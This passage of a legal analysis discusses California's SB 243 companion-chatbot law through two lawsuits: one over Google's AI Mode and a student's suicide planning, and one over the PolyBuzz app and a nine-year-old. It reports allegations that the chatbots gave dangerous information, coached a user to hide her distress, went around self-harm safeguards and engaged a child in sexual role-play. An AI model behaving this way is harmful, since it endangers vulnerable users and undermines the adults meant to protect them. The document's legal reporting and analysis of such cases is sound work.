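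Her school had blocked the Gemini and ChatGPT apps but not Google Search, according to *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The family alleges that she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March. They say AI Mode convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders, gave her dangerous information, helped her plan her funeral and coached her to hide her distress.

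On 17 March 2026 the school's monitoring software flagged a document Emma was writing, and her parents intervened in time. She survived, had an emergency psychiatric evaluation and now attends therapy weekly, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). If the family can prove causation, it should have little trouble showing an injury in fact.

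Google spokesperson Jose Castaneda told AFP that the company was reviewing the claims and took them "very seriously". Google argues that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm and against attempts to get around them. Andrew Liddell, one of the family's lawyers, replied that the safeguards were plainly insufficient because Emma could keep returning to the subject.

AFP dates the filing to Monday, 2 November, while the lawyers give 4 November. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case moved to federal court on the 4th, which probably explains the difference. Federal law limits a company's ability to move a case out of its home state's courts, and Google is based in California, so the family may be able to have the case sent back to state court. If it stays in federal court, the judge could be among the first to interpret SB 243, but California's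 courts would not have to follow that interpretation.

The complaint contains eight claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026). Seven use older law: two for strict product liability, three for negligence, one for fraudulent concealment and one for negligent infliction of emotional distress. The eighth alleges a violation of SB 243. The lawyers' page cites only section 22601, which contains definitions and imposes no duties, so the page doesn't identify the rule Google allegedly broke.

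The self-harm protocol requirement is the most obvious basis for the family's SB 243 claim, since it protects users of every age. The family also complains that Google never alerted anyone, but SB 243 does not require alerts to parents or schools. The law's duties began on 1 January 2026, so the family can use the December conversations only to support its other claims.

Google can plausibly argue that AI Mode is not a companion chatbot, because it is part of a search engine and SB 243 excludes a bot that people use only for "productivity and analysis related to source information". But the exclusion does not cover a bot that people also use for other purposes, and Emma's alleged use was very different from looking up sources. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the family would have to show that AI Mode can meet a user's social needs. Whether it remembered her earlier sessions could matter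 a great deal, especially if the judge thinks a companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship.

Emma's home in North Carolina is a separate obstacle, because California courts presume that the state's laws do not apply to events elsewhere unless legislators clearly intended them to. Google is an operator under SB 243 if it offers a companion chatbot to any user in California, and section 22605 gives the right to sue to "a person", without requiring that the person live in the state. The family can also reply that Google designed AI Mode in California, where it would also have set up any protocol. If a court accepted this argument, people across the country could use SB 243 against California companies. If not, the family would lose the SB 243 claim but could continue with the other seven.

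Google's knowledge of Emma's age would matter only if the family also relied on the rules for known minors. The family's evidence of that knowledge looks fairly good. Emma used a school account, and the complaint alleges that Google withholds chat records from student account holders but gives them to ordinary users. If so, Google's systems can distinguish student accounts from ordinary ones, although a student account doesn't prove that its user is a minor, because a few school pupils are already 18.

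Google has challenged the use of product liability law in a similar case. Joel Gavalas sued the company in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old Gemini user in Florida (Bloomberg Government, *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). In May, Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that product liability does not fit a chatbot's changing outputs and that the father had alleged no basis for his unfair competition claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). An SB 243 claim avoids the first argument because the statute applies to companion chatbots whether or not they count as products.

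### Connelly's suit over PolyBuzz

The second suit concerns an app much closer to the ones legislators had in mind. Nadeze Connelly, of the San Francisco Bay Area, sued on behalf of her nine-year-old daughter. The defendants are Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, which makes the companion app PolyBuzz. Barmann (2026) reports in *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm* that Connelly filed in Los Angeles County Superior Court in the week of 30 November 2026. Her claims include negligence, product liability and a violation of SB 243.

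Connelly alleges that an advertisement on YouTube, which Google owns, led her daughter to PolyBuzz even though the girl's YouTube account was linked to a child under 13. Google's app store rated PolyBuzz for users aged 17 and over, but the girl could still download it. A character posing as a classmate then engaged her in sexually explicit role-play. Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) describes days of such conversations. The girl is now in therapy. By 4 December neither company had publicly answered the allegations.

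PolyBuzz offers more than 10 million characters, many of them romantic or sexual, so it very probably meets the definition of a companion chatbot. Knowledge of the child's age is a harder issue, because the company most likely to have known it may not have duties under SB 243. Google's YouTube records allegedly connected the account with a child, but an app store is probably not an operator of the apps it distributes. Cloud Whale, the operator, could say that nobody told it what Google knew.

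Connelly's best answer to Cloud Whale is that her daughter told the chatbot early on that she was under 13. This could force a court to decide whether an operator knows what a user tells its chatbot if no employee reads the message. PolyBuzz has a teen mode that blocks inappropriate conversations and cannot be turned off once it is on. Cloud Whale evidently had a way to protect children, so its failure to act on the girl's statement of her age is harder to excuse. The teen mode is better evidence of negligence than of actual knowledge.

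Even if Connelly proves that Cloud Whale knew, the rule on sexual content may not help her much, because it mostly leaves out written role-play, the subject of her published allegations. She would have to argue that the character was directly urging the child herself. Legislators chose the word "visual" for the rule and later let SB 300, which would have removed it, die. An app might therefore be able to do this to a nine-year-old without breaking that rule, which would be a strange result.

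Connelly's lawyer, Zach Zaharoff, says the girl saw no warnings or disclaimers from either company. This could support a claim under section 22604, which requires operators to give every user a general warning. The claim would still require proof that the missing warning caused the harm. A nine-year-old would probably have ignored the warning, though her mother might have deleted the app after seeing it.

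### Free speech as a defence

Companies often challenge a new state law by suing the attorney general before anyone sues them under it. NetChoice, a technology trade association, did so over California's 2024 law on addictive social media. Tech Policy Press' *August September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court allowed that law to take effect while the challenge continued. On 4 November 2026, Google, TikTok and Meta each sued California over its newer law on addictive features for users under 16, according to The New Indian Express.

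SB 243 is harder to challenge in this way because it doesn't assign an official to enforce it. A company could sue the attorney general, arguing that he might use the Unfair Competition Law to do so, but a judge might want evidence that he was likely to. The first ruling on whether SB 243 violates the First Amendment may therefore well come from a case like Emma's, in which an injured child sues the company.

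The free speech defence would probably be weak against the requirement to disclose that a chatbot is AI, because the disclosure is a plain fact. It would be stronger against the duty to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, because that rule depends on what the chatbot writes. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the companies in *Garcia* failed to show at an early stage that free speech barred the mother's claims. But the judge applied older liability law, so she did not have to decide whether a state may require a protocol that limits a chatbot's replies.

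A court could also avoid the broadest free speech question. For example, a judge could penalise an operator for having no protocol without deciding which sentences the First Amendment protects. The court would have to examine the content more closely if the operator had a protocol but it missed a dangerous conversation.

It may be some time before a higher court answers these questions. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several suits over harm to teenagers (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Families have good reasons to accept a settlement, including money for treatment and an end to arguments about their child's private messages, but each settlement leaves the meaning of the law as uncertain as before.

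### Section 230 as a defence

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory review, the injured person can usually sue the user but not the website. Section 230 also overrides state laws that conflict with it, so it could block a claim under SB 243.

Section 230 fits a chatbot's own replies poorly. The company's model composes them, so the company looks much more like their author than their host. Operators can argue that the model only rearranges other people's text, or that a user who wrote the character is responsible for what it says. The second argument has some force if the character's description specifically called for the harmful behaviour. Neither argument is likely to succeed when the company built both the model and the product, but higher courts have not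 settled the matter for generative AI.

Section 230 should give Google little protection in Emma's case, because Google's own model generated the messages. In Connelly's case, Google can argue that it merely hosted another company's advertisement and app, PolyBuzz. Connelly will presumably respond that she is suing over Google's own decision to show the advertisement to a child. Courts have often protected services that recommend other people's content, so the hosting argument is probably Google's best defence in either case.

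Claims about missing notices should be the least vulnerable to Section 230, since a break reminder is part of an app's design and an operator can display one without removing or checking anything other people wrote. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed the parents of two boys killed in a car crash to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents' claim concerned Snap's design of its own product.

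### Whether the repeal ends pending claims

Adam's Law deletes section 22602(c), which sets the rules for known minors, on 1 January 2027, about a month after Connelly sued. Her claims under older law will continue, but operators can argue that any claim based on the deleted rules ends that day.

They would rely on *Governing Board v. Mann*, a 1977 California Supreme Court decision. A school board had tried to dismiss a teacher because he had been convicted of possessing marijuana. While the case was on appeal, the legislature barred public agencies from using such convictions in this way, and the court held that the board could no longer dismiss him. The court applied the rule that repealing a statute ends pending cases that rest solely on it, unless the legislature preserved those cases or the claimant's rights had already vested. Vesting normally requires a final judgment.

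Section 22602(c) seems to fit that rule. Common law, which courts develop through their decisions, never required a three-hour reminder, so a claim over a missing reminder rests entirely on SB 243. The amended section 22602 has no clause preserving claims over earlier violations, and no suit filed in late 2026 will reach a final judgment by January 1, 2027.

Families have two fairly good replies. Section 22605 still lets anyone injured by a violation of the chapter sue, and the operator's conduct was a violation when it happened. They can also argue that legislators replaced the rules instead of abandoning them, since courts sometimes treat a new statute that re-enacts an old one as its continuation. But Adam's Law looks less like a continuation because it differs from section 22602(c) in many details, its replacement rules begin six months later, and it removes the $1,000 minimum.

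The deletion may do only limited damage to the two existing suits. Emma's SB 243 claim would survive if it rests on the self-harm protocol, which Adam's Law keeps. Connelly could still rely on the general warning in section 22604. Both families have also sued for negligence, which does not depend on SB 243. They could argue that the rules in force in 2026 show what a careful company should have done for a child.

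The child in the reminder example would be in a much worse position, because the claim rests entirely on the missed reminders. If *Mann* applies, the family could lose all of it, whether it was worth $1,000 or $90,000. Section 22602(c) will have been in force for exactly one year, and few lawsuits finish that quickly, so courts might never award anyone damages under it. If legislators pass an urgency bill to close the six-month gap in 2027, they could also use it to preserve claims over violations in 2026.
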